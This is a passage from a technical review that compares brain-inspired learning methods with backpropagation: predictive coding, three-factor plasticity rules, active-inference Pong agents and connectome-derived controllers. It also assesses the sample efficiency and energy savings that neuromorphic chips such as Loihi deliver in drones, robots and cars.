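Here δ_j is the error attributed to unit j, f′(a_j) is the slope of its response curve, w_kj is the weight from j to a unit k in the next layer, and x_i is the activity of unit i, which sends signals to j.

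A synapse can register the signal that arrives at it, but it has no obvious way to detect the strengths of the synapses that the receiving neuron makes on other cells, or those cells' errors. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz make this point in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (2017). In backpropagation, a computer calculates each change in a synapse's strength using information from many neurons, often ones not connected to that synapse, while a brain has to make the change using information available at the synapse.

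Synapses also carry signals one way, so sending errors backward would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks* describes how Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the matching strengths with fixed random ones, and small networks still learned. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested this method and some related ones on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and all of them did far worse than backpropagation.

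A third difficulty is timing. Backpropagation has to store every unit's activity until the error comes back, whereas neurons don't pause for a separate learning phase. Brains may still do something equivalent. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes a circuit with dedicated error neurons that learns continuously and avoids several of these difficulties.

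### Spike timing and a broadcast reward

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity needs only local signals. When the sending cell fires first, by a time Δt, the synapse strengthens by

Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ)

With τ at 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds between spikes produces 61 percent of the maximum change in connection strength. In 2015, Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used this spike-timing rule to train a network of 6,400 excitatory neurons, which classified handwritten digits with 95 percent accuracy. They used labels only after training, to identify which digit each neuron responded to most. Ordinary networks trained by backpropagation exceed 98 percent on the same digits. The spike-timing rule picks up recurring patterns whether or not they matter for a task.

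Three-factor rules add that information. In the neuroscience literature summarised by *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, changes at a synapse depend on activity on both sides, its current strength and a reward signal that reaches the whole network. A simple version is

Δw = η × M × e

where M is the reward minus the reward the network expected, and e is an eligibility trace, a fading local record that both cells were recently active.

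Suppose two neurons fire together half a second before the paddle hits the ball in Pong. Their synapse gets a trace of 1, which decays with a time constant of one second, so by the time of the hit e has fallen to e^(−0.5), or 0.607. The hit earns a reward of 1 where the network expected 0.4, so M is 0.6. With η = 0.1,

Δw = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.607 ≈ 0.036

and a synapse of strength 0.500 rises to 0.536. If the paddle had missed, M would have been −0.4 and the strength would have dropped to 0.476.

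Every synapse with a fresh trace gets the same credit, including the many that had nothing to do with the hit, and the accidental changes cancel only over many trials. In 2005, Justin Werfel, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung calculated how much this slows learning in a simple linear network trained with node perturbation, a three-factor rule that adds random noise to each output unit and reinforces whatever noise came before an improvement. Even at its best learning rate, node perturbation was slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of output units. That is tolerable for a network with three actions but impractical for one with thousands of units to correct.

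E-prop, which Guillaume Bellec, Franz Scherr and colleagues published in 2020, keeps the trace but replaces the single reward with a separate learning signal for each neuron:

Δw_ji = −η × Σ_t L_j(t) × e_ji(t)

In e-prop, the learning signal L_j(t) is a weighted sum of the output errors at time t. E-prop trains spiking networks with loops, where the usual method, backpropagation through time, has to store the network's recent history. It came close to that method in recognising speech sounds, and a reward-driven version learned to play Atari Pong. But e-prop leaves some terms out of the true gradient, so there is little reason to expect it to need fewer examples. It does save memory, which matters more for learning on a chip than for sample efficiency.

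Copying neurons' spikes without their learning rule changes even less. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026) used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to control a simulated two-legged walker, but replaced the network that chooses actions with a spiking one. They trained both versions by backpropagation, using a smooth substitute for the slope of a spike. Over ten runs at each of four network sizes, they found no significant difference in reward. At the largest size, 70 percent of the spiking agents and 80 percent of the conventional ones solved the task. With so few runs and such scattered scores, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. On an ordinary computer, training took an average of 61 minutes for the spiking version and 21 for the conventional one.

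### Settling before learning

Predictive coding is the best-developed rival to backpropagation. Each layer of the network tries to predict the activity of the next, and the network has an "energy" that adds up the squared errors of these predictions. Leaving out the response curves, the error at layer l is

ε_l = x_l − w_(l−1) × x_(l−1)

During learning, the computer fixes the input and the correct output, then lets the activity in between settle so as to lower the energy:

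Δx_l = γ × (−ε_l + w_lᵀ × ε_(l+1))

Only then do the weights change:

Δw_l = α × ε_(l+1) × x_l

Both updates use signals only from neighbouring cells. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call the principle prospective configuration, because the neurons first take on the activity they should have after learning, and the synapses then consolidate it.

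Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because its ear is injured. In a simple network model of this, one input feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds one output for sound and one for smell, and every weight is 1. Both outputs start at 1, and the targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron and the weight from there to sound. With a learning rate of 0.2, both fall to 0.8. In predictive coding, the hidden neuron first settles at 2/3, a compromise between what the river predicts and what the two senses report. At that level the smell output would be too low, so a positive error appears there, and the weight to smell goes up to make up for the loss:

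| | Sound (should be 0) | Smell (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of predictive coding | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation corrects the bear's sound prediction faster at this learning rate, but it also worsens the smell prediction, which was already right. For each unit of improvement in sound, smell worsens by 0.56 units with backpropagation and 0.17 with predictive coding.

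Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, worked out when this matters. In a deep network without response curves, let r be the error at the output. A small step of backpropagation changes the output by

Σ_l c_l × M_l × r

where c_l is a plain number for layer l, and M_l is a matrix built from the weights above that layer. These matrices twist the correction away from r. Predictive coding changes the output by

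Σ_l c_l × M_l × S⁻¹ × r, with S = Σ_l M_l

If the numbers c_l are the same in every layer, the matrices cancel and the correction points directly at the target. They are never exactly equal, so the matrices still distort the correction's direction, but much less. The improvement is largest in deep, narrow or pre-trained networks, where the matrices distort it most.

This properly explains an advantage in sample efficiency, and such explanations are too rare in this field. It also suggests that the advantage isn't unique to biology. Oliviers and colleagues note that natural gradient methods, which rescale the ordinary gradient, already produce corrections that point straight at the target. Those methods have had little influence on large-scale deep learning.

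Song and colleagues compared predictive coding with backpropagation on small tasks, using the best learning rate for each method. Predictive coding learned faster in a 15-layer network that classified pictures of clothing from 60 examples per category. It also did better when the weights changed after every example, when the network alternated between two tasks, and on three classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. Its lead was particularly large when the researchers kept reshuffling what half of the output neurons stood for. Robots face similar conditions, because their examples arrive one at a time and the world around them changes.

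Two details of the method favour predictive coding. Song and colleagues used only 32 neurons in each hidden layer for most of the clothing tests, because large networks exceed 95 percent accuracy on these pictures with any learning rule. This is a sensible way to make a difference visible, but the difference disappears in a bigger network. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, they also made backpropagation update its weights 16 times on each batch to match predictive coding, although backpropagation is not normally used this way.

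Settling also takes computation. In most of Song and colleagues' tasks, it ended after about 60 steps, and each step takes roughly as much computation as a whole backward pass of backpropagation, according to *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020). An engineer with scarce data and plenty of computing time might accept about sixty times as much computation per update. Song and colleagues hope that analog hardware will do the settling with almost no extra computation.

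### What happens in larger networks

The same 2020 paper predicted that scaling predictive coding up to residual networks and transformers "should be relatively straightforward". It hasn't been. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* and *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks*, both from 2026, each offer a repair and test it against the standard version. The table gives the first study's results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and the second's for a plain fully connected network:

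| Task and network | Backpropagation | Standard predictive coding | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 51.0% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 55.9% | 74.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories), ResNet-18 | 44.9% | 12.0% | 19.7% |

*A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) closes the gap by changing the order in which the layers settle. In the ResNet-18 tests of *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026), all three methods went through the same images 50 times, so accuracy is a fair measure of how much each learned from the data. Standard predictive coding learned much less efficiently. Depth seems to be the main obstacle. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports that predictive coding matched backpropagation in shallow networks but did poorly in deeper ones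 until a combination of fixes restored the match. A thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), describes networks of more than 100 layers that learned well, but only on simple tasks.

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) reports the best result so far on full-size ImageNet. The top five guesses of its 10-layer network missed the correct category for 13.2 percent of test images, against 12.2 percent with backpropagation. The network learned by nudging, which pushes the output slightly towards the right answer. On a reduced version of ImageNet, nudging did much better than clamping, which holds the output at a fixed value. But Song and colleagues warn that the smaller the push, the more closely such a network imitates backpropagation, and they attribute their own gains to letting the activity change a lot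 before the weights do. Predictive coding may therefore be scaling up by losing the property that made it sample-efficient. Training the ImageNet network on a tenth of the images, with both methods and several strengths of nudge, would help to settle this.

### Active-inference agents at Pong

Researchers have also used the theory behind DishBrain's feedback to build software players. These can play the same game as the cultures for the same number of rallies, so the two can be compared.

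Khajehnejad and colleagues' Pong preprint reported a first attempt in an appendix. Paul, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biological Intelligence*, developed it further. Their agent divides the court into 38 ball distances, 8 ball heights and 8 paddle heights, which makes 2,432 situations. For each situation it keeps a score for moving up, moving down and staying put. At every step it adjusts the scores of its last few moves in proportion to

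1 − 2Γ

where Γ is a running estimate of risk. Γ starts at 0.55, so recent moves count slightly against themselves. Successes lower it, and once it drops below 0.5 recent moves count in their own favour. At Γ = 0.2, for example, the factor is 0.6.

This is a three-factor rule applied to a table. The factors are the situation, the action and a signal shared by the whole agent.

Over 70 rallies of Pong, agents that remembered only their last one or two steps played about as well as the human and mouse cultures, and agents that remembered four steps beat both on hits per rally, aces and long rallies. Agents that planned ahead improved about as much as the human cultures, but looking more than ten steps ahead made them worse. The memory-based agent learns only a table of 7,296 numbers, so the cultures' lead over deep networks needn't depend on anything unique to living cells.

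The agent had an advantage over the deep networks because it received exact positions, including the paddle's, while they worked from images or incomplete coordinates. Its performance is also sensitive to its design. In the earlier appendix, Khajehnejad and colleagues found that an agent needed a memory of seven steps to match the human cultures, and that three steps were not enough under the same rule. Paul and colleagues remark that tiny changes to a model's structure affect how well it plays.

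Other active-inference players get much of their knowledge from the programmer. Karl Friston and colleagues reproduced the DishBrain experiment in simulation in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023). Their agent learned to play within 512 time steps, but it began with the knowledge that the game's 40 hidden states follow one another in a fixed loop. Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *JAXbounce*, point out that such tests mostly used tiny grids, such as 5 by 6 squares, and built a version with continuous movement. Their agents know the game's physics from the start, so they test planning under noise more than learning. The planning is expensive. An agent that compares 300 plans of 100 steps at each of 150 moments makes

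300 × 100 × 150 = 4.5 million

predictions to catch one ball, in a trial that lasts two and a half seconds. When the agents had to see the court as an image, finer images made them worse. With a clean picture and a ball falling at an angle, they caught 83 percent at 16 by 16 pixels and 33 percent at 64 by 64. Kaul and colleagues did not include a deep reinforcement learning agent for comparison.

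*AXIOM* (2025), from the company Verses, did include strong opponents, the sample-efficient Atari agents BBF and DreamerV3. Each agent had 10,000 steps in each of ten simple games. These are five of the results, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce (similar to Pong) | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
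| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

According to the paper's text, AXIOM matches or beats both systems it was compared with in every game, but in the paper's table it scores below both in Drive and Cross. Its lead in Bounce is also smaller than it looks, because scores varied by 13 to 16 points from run to run. But its leads in Hunt and Gold are very large, and it achieved them with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

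AXIOM, which has no biological or artificial neurons, assumes that a picture consists of objects, that objects move in a few simple ways, and that they affect each other mainly when they come close. The same team designed the games, using single-coloured shapes that fit these assumptions. People brought the same kind of knowledge about objects to Dubey and colleagues' platform game, and it seems to help a machine just as much. The AXIOM team acknowledges that it built this knowledge in by hand, and leaves more complex games such as Atari to future work.

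### Circuits copied from worms and flies

Copying a circuit means keeping its wiring and letting ordinary training set the connection strengths. The best-known case is a driving controller that Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues published in 2020. It steers a car with 19 neurons and 253 connections, arranged in layers like those of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, with interneurons feeding command neurons, which feed a motor neuron. The connections within that layout are random, so the controller follows the worm's general wiring pattern without reproducing a specific worm circuit.

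Its neurons are "liquid", which means that the speed of their response depends on their input. Each follows an equation of the form

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) × x + f × A

where f grows or shrinks with the signals coming in and A is a constant. The neuron's effective time constant is τ / (1 + τ × f). If τ is one second, a neuron with f at 0 responds over a second, and one with f at 4 responds over a fifth of a second.

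The count of 19 neurons excludes the conventional image network, which has tens of thousands of weights and turns the camera picture into 32 features that the worm-like controller takes as input. Lechner and colleagues trained the whole system by gradient descent to imitate recorded human driving. It stayed in lane with far fewer neurons than the standard networks they compared it with, and noise in the camera image disturbed it less. Every network learned from the same recordings, so the experiment is evidence about size and robustness but doesn't show that the worm-like controller needed less driving data.

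In 2023 Makram Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained liquid networks to imitate a pilot flying a drone towards a target in a forest, then tested them in other seasons and surroundings. The liquid networks handled the changes better than standard networks did. For a vehicle, that may matter more than quick learning, because collecting data in every kind of weather is expensive. But these networks no longer have much in common with the worm's nervous system. The benefit probably comes from the liquid equation, which anyone can use with any wiring.

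Flies offer a stricter test, because researchers have mapped the connections of a whole adult fly brain. Such a map, or connectome, records which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strongly each synapse acts. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-vision system and estimated the missing values by training it with gradient descent to detect movement in video. The trained network then predicted the responses of many types of real fly neuron. FlyGM, a 2026 system, uses the whole-brain map as the controller of a simulated fly body. In the reported tests, this controller learned from less experience than a random network, a standard deep network, or a rewired version in which each neuron kept its number of connections.

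The comparison with a rewired network makes this result some of the best evidence that copied wiring can improve sample efficiency. It fits Zador's argument that much of an animal's learning happened through evolution and is stored in its brain's wiring. However, the fly's wiring was tested on the body it evolved to steer, and it might help a four-wheeled delivery robot no more than a random network would.

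### Biology or more computation

Zador and many other researchers argue in a 2023 paper on "NeuroAI", the use of neuroscience to improve AI, that machines still lack skills that animals share, such as moving through an unfamiliar place and adapting when their bodies or surroundings change. They see studying brains as the way to find what is missing. Their argument has precedents in convolutional networks, which took their layout from the visual cortex, and reinforcement learning, which developed alongside research on animal learning.

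Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued the opposite in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but search and learning, which are general methods that could use more computation, overtook systems built this way every time.

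The results above mostly support Sutton's view. Predictive coding's advantage in small networks disappears in larger ones. Hand-built knowledge about objects works best in games made of simple objects, but its developers have not yet applied it to Atari, where more general agents already do well in some games. Even in the successful circuits copied from neurons, backpropagation set the connection strengths.

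But Sutton's lesson is about which methods win as computation grows, so it applies less where experience or computing power is scarce. A physical robot can't collect a billion trials, and a small drone can carry only limited computing hardware. His warning also doesn't really apply to prospective configuration, which builds in no knowledge of any task and uses extra computation to learn more from each example, in line with his advice. However, it has not yet worked in large networks. I expect biology to contribute more through structure for particular small machines than through a general replacement for backpropagation, and the fly controller is the most promising sign of this.

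A group at the University of Maryland (UMD) draws a different conclusion from the same record. In UMD's *Neural Dynamics Platform*, a plan for research with the US Army's laboratory, the group concedes that designs inspired by biology "have generally underperformed". It proposes joining a living neural network to an artificial one for rapid decisions in combat. If nobody knows which feature of neurons the software copies are missing, using living neurons is a reasonable way to include it. But a culture of neurons also lacks much of what a brain has, and the page describing the platform reports no results.

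### Reading a rule out of a living culture

The group also wants to use measurements from living networks to design the artificial half of its system. This would be the most direct form of transfer, in which researchers record a culture while it learns, work out the rule its synapses follow, and run that rule in software.

Tools exist for the middle step. The method in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* starts with a general formula for how a synapse changes, then uses gradient descent to adjust the formula until a simulated network reproduces recorded neural activity or behaviour. It infers the rule from this indirect evidence because nobody can record large numbers of synapses as they change. Similarly, in 2023 Takuya Isomura and colleagues fitted a model based on the free energy principle to early recordings from cultured rat neurons, and the model predicted how the cultures'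 responses would later develop.

Recent work on cultures that play games has not yet done this. Paul and colleagues call their model "experiment-informed", but they took only the input format and the number of rallies from the DishBrain experiments. The 2026 studies described earlier recorded many spikes but used them to choose stimulation settings, sort cultures into types and train decoders.

Inferring the learning rule is harder with an electrode array than in an animal with a mapped brain, because sixty electrodes can't show which of 200,000 neurons connect, and many different rules could produce the same slow drift in firing. A convincing study would fit a rule to some cultures and use it to predict, move by move, how others change under feedback they have never had. It would then test whether a simulated network using that rule learns the grid task as quickly as the cultures did.

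## Neuromorphic chips measured in robots, drones and vehicles

A neuromorphic chip copies how neurons communicate, but not necessarily how they learn. Engineers usually train the network on ordinary processors and then load it onto the chip. A robot built this way may use very little power and still learn nothing once it is switched on, so claims about low power use and fast learning need separate evidence.

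### How the chips run a spiking network

Each unit in a spiking network keeps a running total that plays the part of a neuron's voltage:

v(t) = λ × v(t−1) + Σ w_i × s_i(t)

Here s_i is 1 if input i spiked in this time step and 0 otherwise, w_i is the strength of its connection, and λ is a number below 1 that makes old input fade. When v passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike and resets. With λ = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and one input of strength 0.4 that spikes at every step, v rises to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, so the unit fires on the third step.

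On a neuromorphic chip, a spike triggers computation. When a unit fires, the chip looks up its connections and adds each one's weight to the receiving unit's total. This requires no multiplication, and silent units use almost no energy. The chip also splits its memory among many small cores, so each weight is stored beside the circuit that uses it. *The More the Merrier* (Eames, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's research chip Loihi 2 as having 128 such cores, each with room for 8,192 neurons. Other chips use analog circuits whose currents and voltages behave somewhat like a real neuron's.

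Spikes are a coarse way to express a number. A unit that runs for five steps can spike between zero and five times, so it can express only six values. Engineers can add steps or spread the number over more units, but Banerjee, Gava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Spiking Neurons for Linear Quadratic Regulator Control*, warn that the extra units raise power consumption. Another option, available on Loihi 2, is a "graded" spike that carries a whole number. Networks that use graded spikes are closer to conventional networks that transmit only changes.

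*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes off-chip learning, where engineers train on standard hardware and transfer the weights, from on-chip learning, where the chip changes its own weights. Loihi has circuits for on-chip learning, which apply local rules like those in the previous section. A digital chip's weights are ordinary numbers, so engineers can copy what one robot has learned to another. Nobody can do this with a culture of living neurons.

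### When sparse firing saves energy

Published estimates of the savings often count only arithmetic. *STEP* (2025), a test platform for spiking versions of transformers, uses 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication and addition, 0.9 for an addition alone, and 3.12 for reading one bit from a cache. Fetching an eight-bit weight therefore takes about 25 picojoules. If a conventional network uses each connection once per input, and a spiking network uses it whenever the sending unit fires, the energy per connection is

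conventional: 4.6 + 25 = 29.6 pJ

spiking: T × r × (0.9 + 25) pJ

where T is the number of time steps and r is the chance of a spike in each. With five steps:

| Network | Arithmetic only | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.6 pJ | 29.6 pJ |
| Spiking, 5% of units fire per step | 0.2 pJ | 6.5 pJ |
| Spiking, 20% | 0.9 pJ | 25.9 pJ |
| Spiking, 40% | 1.8 pJ | 51.7 pJ |

The spiking network uses less energy for arithmetic than the conventional network at every firing rate. When memory is included, it uses more energy once more than about 23 percent of units fire per step. This simple model leaves out traffic between cores, among other things. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a fuller model and puts the limit for five steps at 5.7 percent, compared with a conventional network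 that uses low-precision numbers. *STEP* similarly found that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than a low-precision conventional one, but more in total.

Inactivity saves energy only if the circuits can skip the work. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, tested this on the chip. Silencing half of the inputs shortened the spike-processing phase by 28 percent. Running the learning circuits once per image instead of at every time step made the whole process 5.6 times faster. But updating only one unit instead of all saved no time, because the chip reads every adjustable connection before it determines which ones to change.

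### Drones steered by Loihi

In *Neuromorphic control for optic-flow-based landings of MAVs using the Loihi processor* (2020), Dupeyroux, Hagenaars and colleagues put the first version of Loihi on a small drone. A network of 35 neurons, evolved in simulation, controlled the thrust during landing. In *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip* (2021), Loihi updated its estimate of the horizon's angle 20,000 times a second, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary processor. This helped the drone track fast rotations, but its motors took 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond, which left much of the chip's speed unused.

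The best-known flight came from the Delft group behind the 2020 landings. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (preprint 2023, published 2024), Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues gave a one-kilogram drone a downward-facing event camera, in which each pixel works independently and signals only changes in brightness. About 28,800 spiking neurons on Loihi estimated the drone's motion from these signals, and a final layer turned the estimates into commands 200 times a second. The drone could hover, land and fly sideways.

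The team trained the vision network on 25 minutes of recorded camera data and evolved the final layer in a simulator, so none of the learning took place in flight. The vision network's error was about 50 percent higher than that of the best conventional network the team tried.

The paper's headline figure is 27 microjoules per inference (one pass through the network), against about 86,000 for a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. That makes Loihi about 3,200 times more efficient, but the figure counts only the power above idle. The Loihi test board drew 0.938 watts idle and 0.946 watts while working. Its total energy is

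0.946 W / 274 inferences per second ≈ 3.5 millijoules

and the Jetson's is about 160 millijoules, so the ratio falls to 46. The board held 32 chips and the drone needed only two, so the drone's own hardware may do better than that. The Jetson could also do better, because it was running the same spiking network in unoptimised software. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues say themselves that a conventional network would suit it more.

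Even a large efficiency advantage makes little difference to flight time. The Jetson drew 2.2 watts in its low-power mode, and replacing it would save about 1.3 watts. A one-kilogram quadcopter typically needs more than 100 watts to hover, so the saving is around 1 percent of hover power. If the Jetson were still needed for other jobs, it would draw about one watt, and the net saving would be a quarter of a watt.

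Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, tested a harder task, flying around obstacles to a target. In simulation, their spiking system and a conventional version each reached the target in 139 of 144 flights. A real drone with the spiking system succeeded in seven of ten flights indoors and nine of ten outdoors. The system again learned before the flights, mainly in simulation. For the real drone, the team also trained the depth estimates on readings from a depth camera. It attributes the lower success rate indoors partly to the poor quality of these estimates.

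The neuromorphic chip, an older Loihi device, sat in a host computer on the ground and exchanged data with the drone by radio. A Jetson Orin NX on board simulated the spiking vision network, and an ordinary camera tracked the drone's position. Loihi used 0.81 millijoules above idle per navigation decision. The conventional network used 3.02 millijoules on the Jetson in its power-saving mode and 6.55 in its high-performance mode. The abstract's comparison uses the high-performance figure. At 172 decisions a second, Loihi's rate, Loihi would use about 0.4 watts less than the Jetson in power-saving mode, not counting the radio link and the host computer.

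Jiang and colleagues also estimate, rather than measure, that the spiking vision network needs only 19.57 percent of the energy of its conventional counterpart. They counted 563 million operations for each network and assumed 0.9 picojoules per spiking operation and 4.6 per conventional one. Because the counts are nearly equal, sparse firing saved no operations, and the percentage is just 0.9 divided by 4.6. The estimate also leaves out the energy used by memory.

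Spiking networks keep some of their benefit on ordinary chips. *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2026) describes a robot that flew using two spiking networks, trained to imitate another controller, on a five-dollar microcontroller. The spiking controller drew 27 milliwatts and took 680 microseconds per decision, while a conventional one drew 33 milliwatts and took 1,059 microseconds. The spiking controller therefore used roughly half the energy per decision. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, describes a spiking network that stabilised a palm-sized drone 500 times a second, but calls neuromorphic control "an emerging technology rather than a standard tool".

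### A space robot and a robot arm on Loihi 2

Loihi 2 has produced clear savings over a graphics processor, but with lower accuracy. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware*, Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025) controlled a simulated Astrobee, a robot that floats inside the International Space Station. They trained a conventional network with PPO in a simulator, then converted it to send graded spikes when its values change enough.

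Loihi 2 used 0.013 joules per decision in total, and a workstation graphics processor used 0.217. But when the robot had to move half a metre to undock, it finished 20 centimetres from its goal with Loihi 2 and 2 centimetres from it with the graphics processor. On random moves, the errors were 40 and 6 centimetres respectively. Stewart and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding and to the way the conversion encodes values as spikes, and they expect to reduce it.

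The energy comparison depends heavily on its baseline, a workstation processor that the team used only because the simulator required it. Such a processor is a poor choice for a network with only 5,248 weights, and a similar network has already run on Astrobee's own small processor in space. At 4.6 picojoules per operation, the arithmetic for one decision would take 0.024 microjoules, about two millionths of what Loihi 2 used, so nearly all the energy on either machine went to something other than that arithmetic.

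Eames and colleagues ran a much larger system, with about 30,000 neurons, designed to plug a connector into the right socket. It searched for the socket, kept track of those it had rejected and guided the arm towards its choice. On Loihi 2 the whole system drew 0.88 watts and took 88 milliseconds per step, but it was processing recorded camera data. In the tests with a real arm, an ordinary computer simulated most of the neurons, and the arm inserted the plug in 70 percent of attempts. The team says graphics processors would need tens of watts, but this is a guess based on a different and simpler task.

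The learning system in the same project still required a lot of human work. The team trained the socket classifier and the final insertion movement beforehand, and adjusted many of the other 104 relevant settings by trial and error.

### Chips that learn

Four recent systems learned with a neuromorphic chip in the loop. None of them learned on a moving robot.

In *All On-Board*, Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026) ran both a complete reinforcement learner and a simulation of a pole on a cart on Loihi 2. The learner was a table of values for two actions in each of 72 situations, like the table that would suit the cultures' grid task. The team trained 100 agents on the chip and 100 on a laptop processor for each of ten training lengths. The chip's best success rate was 36 percent, after 50,000 updates, and the laptop's was 62 percent, after 90,000. The chip's lower numerical precision probably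 caused the difference.

Including idle power, the chip drew 1.8 watts and the laptop processor drew 43 watts. At those two training lengths, the chip used about 15 joules per successful agent and the laptop used about 1,000. The energy saving is real, but a cheap microcontroller would have been a stricter comparison than a laptop for a table of 144 numbers. Sample efficiency did not improve, because both machines ran the same learning method. The chip completes 50,000 updates in three seconds in simulation, but they would take 17 minutes on a real cart making 50 decisions per second.

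Hajizada and colleagues tested a more useful kind of learning, in which a robot learns to recognise new objects without forgetting old ones. Their network stores example images as prototypes. When an image resembles none of them closely enough, or the network gives the wrong answer, an unused neuron stores the image as a new prototype. They tested the network on recorded robot-vision data with 40 kinds of object. The chip correctly recognised 55 percent of test images after one short video of each kind, and 90 percent after 25.

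The same method in ordinary software scored slightly higher, at 57 and 93 percent. So the quick learning came from the method and from a conventional vision network already trained to extract useful features. The Loihi 2 chip reduced energy use to 0.05 millijoules per learning step, compared with 3.5 on the processor of a Jetson Orin Nano and 9.2 on its graphics unit. It did so despite performing more than six times as many operations, which is good evidence that keeping memory next to computation saves energy.

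The saving shrinks when the vision network is included. The network's most efficient version uses 6.7 millijoules per image above idle, and the learning step on the Jetson's processor adds 0.41. Moving that step to Loihi 2 would cut its energy use to 0.01 millijoules and the total by about 6 percent. To save much more, engineers would have to move the vision network too.

*Training slow silicon neurons to control extremely fast robots* (Ambrosini, Blakowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that used analog neurons to play air hockey. A chip called DYNAP-SE ran 1,020 neurons with fixed random connections. The system chose between two prepared arm movements fifty times a second and had to time them to hit a puck travelling at up to 1.5 metres a second. Its success rate reached 100 percent within 200 attempts when the puck was stationary, and settled above 98 percent after about 1,300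 attempts when the puck's starting position and speed both varied.

The robot was simulated, and the silicon neurons did not learn. A conventional computer used a version of e-prop to adjust the 2,040 weights that read their activity. This is again reservoir computing, with analog circuits in place of a culture. The study provides evidence that analog chips can meet tight deadlines, but little about their sample efficiency or energy use, because it gives no power figure and does not compare the system with a conventional learner on the same task. In *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks*, Haag, Metzner and colleagues (2026) also trained an analog network with the chip in the loop. Their method matched gradient-based training, but they tested it on only two small classification problems.

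How much energy neuromorphic chips save depends on whether idle power counts. These are the ratios for the four studies that give both figures:

| Study | Baseline | Advantage above idle | Advantage in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paredes-Vallés and colleagues | Jetson Nano | 3,200 times | 46 times |
| Stewart and colleagues | Workstation graphics processor | 9 times | 17 times |
| Nesbit and colleagues | Laptop processor | 1,500 times | 67 times |
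| Hajizada and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano processor | about 40 times | 70 times |

Total power is the better measure for a robot that would carry only one of the two devices. If the robot needs a conventional computer anyway, that computer still draws its idle power and the neuromorphic chip adds its own. Neuromorphic chips need not draw much power when idle, however. SynSense's Speck chip, which combines an event camera with a spiking processor, draws less than a milliwatt at rest, according to measurements Man Yao and colleagues published in 2024.

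### Sensors and computers in cars

Event cameras may help cars more through speed than through low power. Each pixel sends a signal within microseconds of the logarithm of its brightness changing by a set amount, without waiting for the next frame. A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a rise in brightness of about 22 percent. In *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (2024), Daniel Gehrig and Davide Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary camera running at 20 frames per second. The combined system detected road users with the delay of a 5,000-frame-per-second camera and the data rate of a 45-frame-per-second one. A conventional deep network processed the signals, so a carmaker could use this system without a neuromorphic chip.

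Event cameras respond to change, so they work less well when little in the scene is changing. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, slow flight produced too few events from distant objects, and the number of successful flights fell from 48 of 48 at two metres a second to 45 at half a metre a second. A car moving slowly towards a stationary obstacle could face the same problem. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues found that flickering lights flood the camera with events, although their drone still landed.

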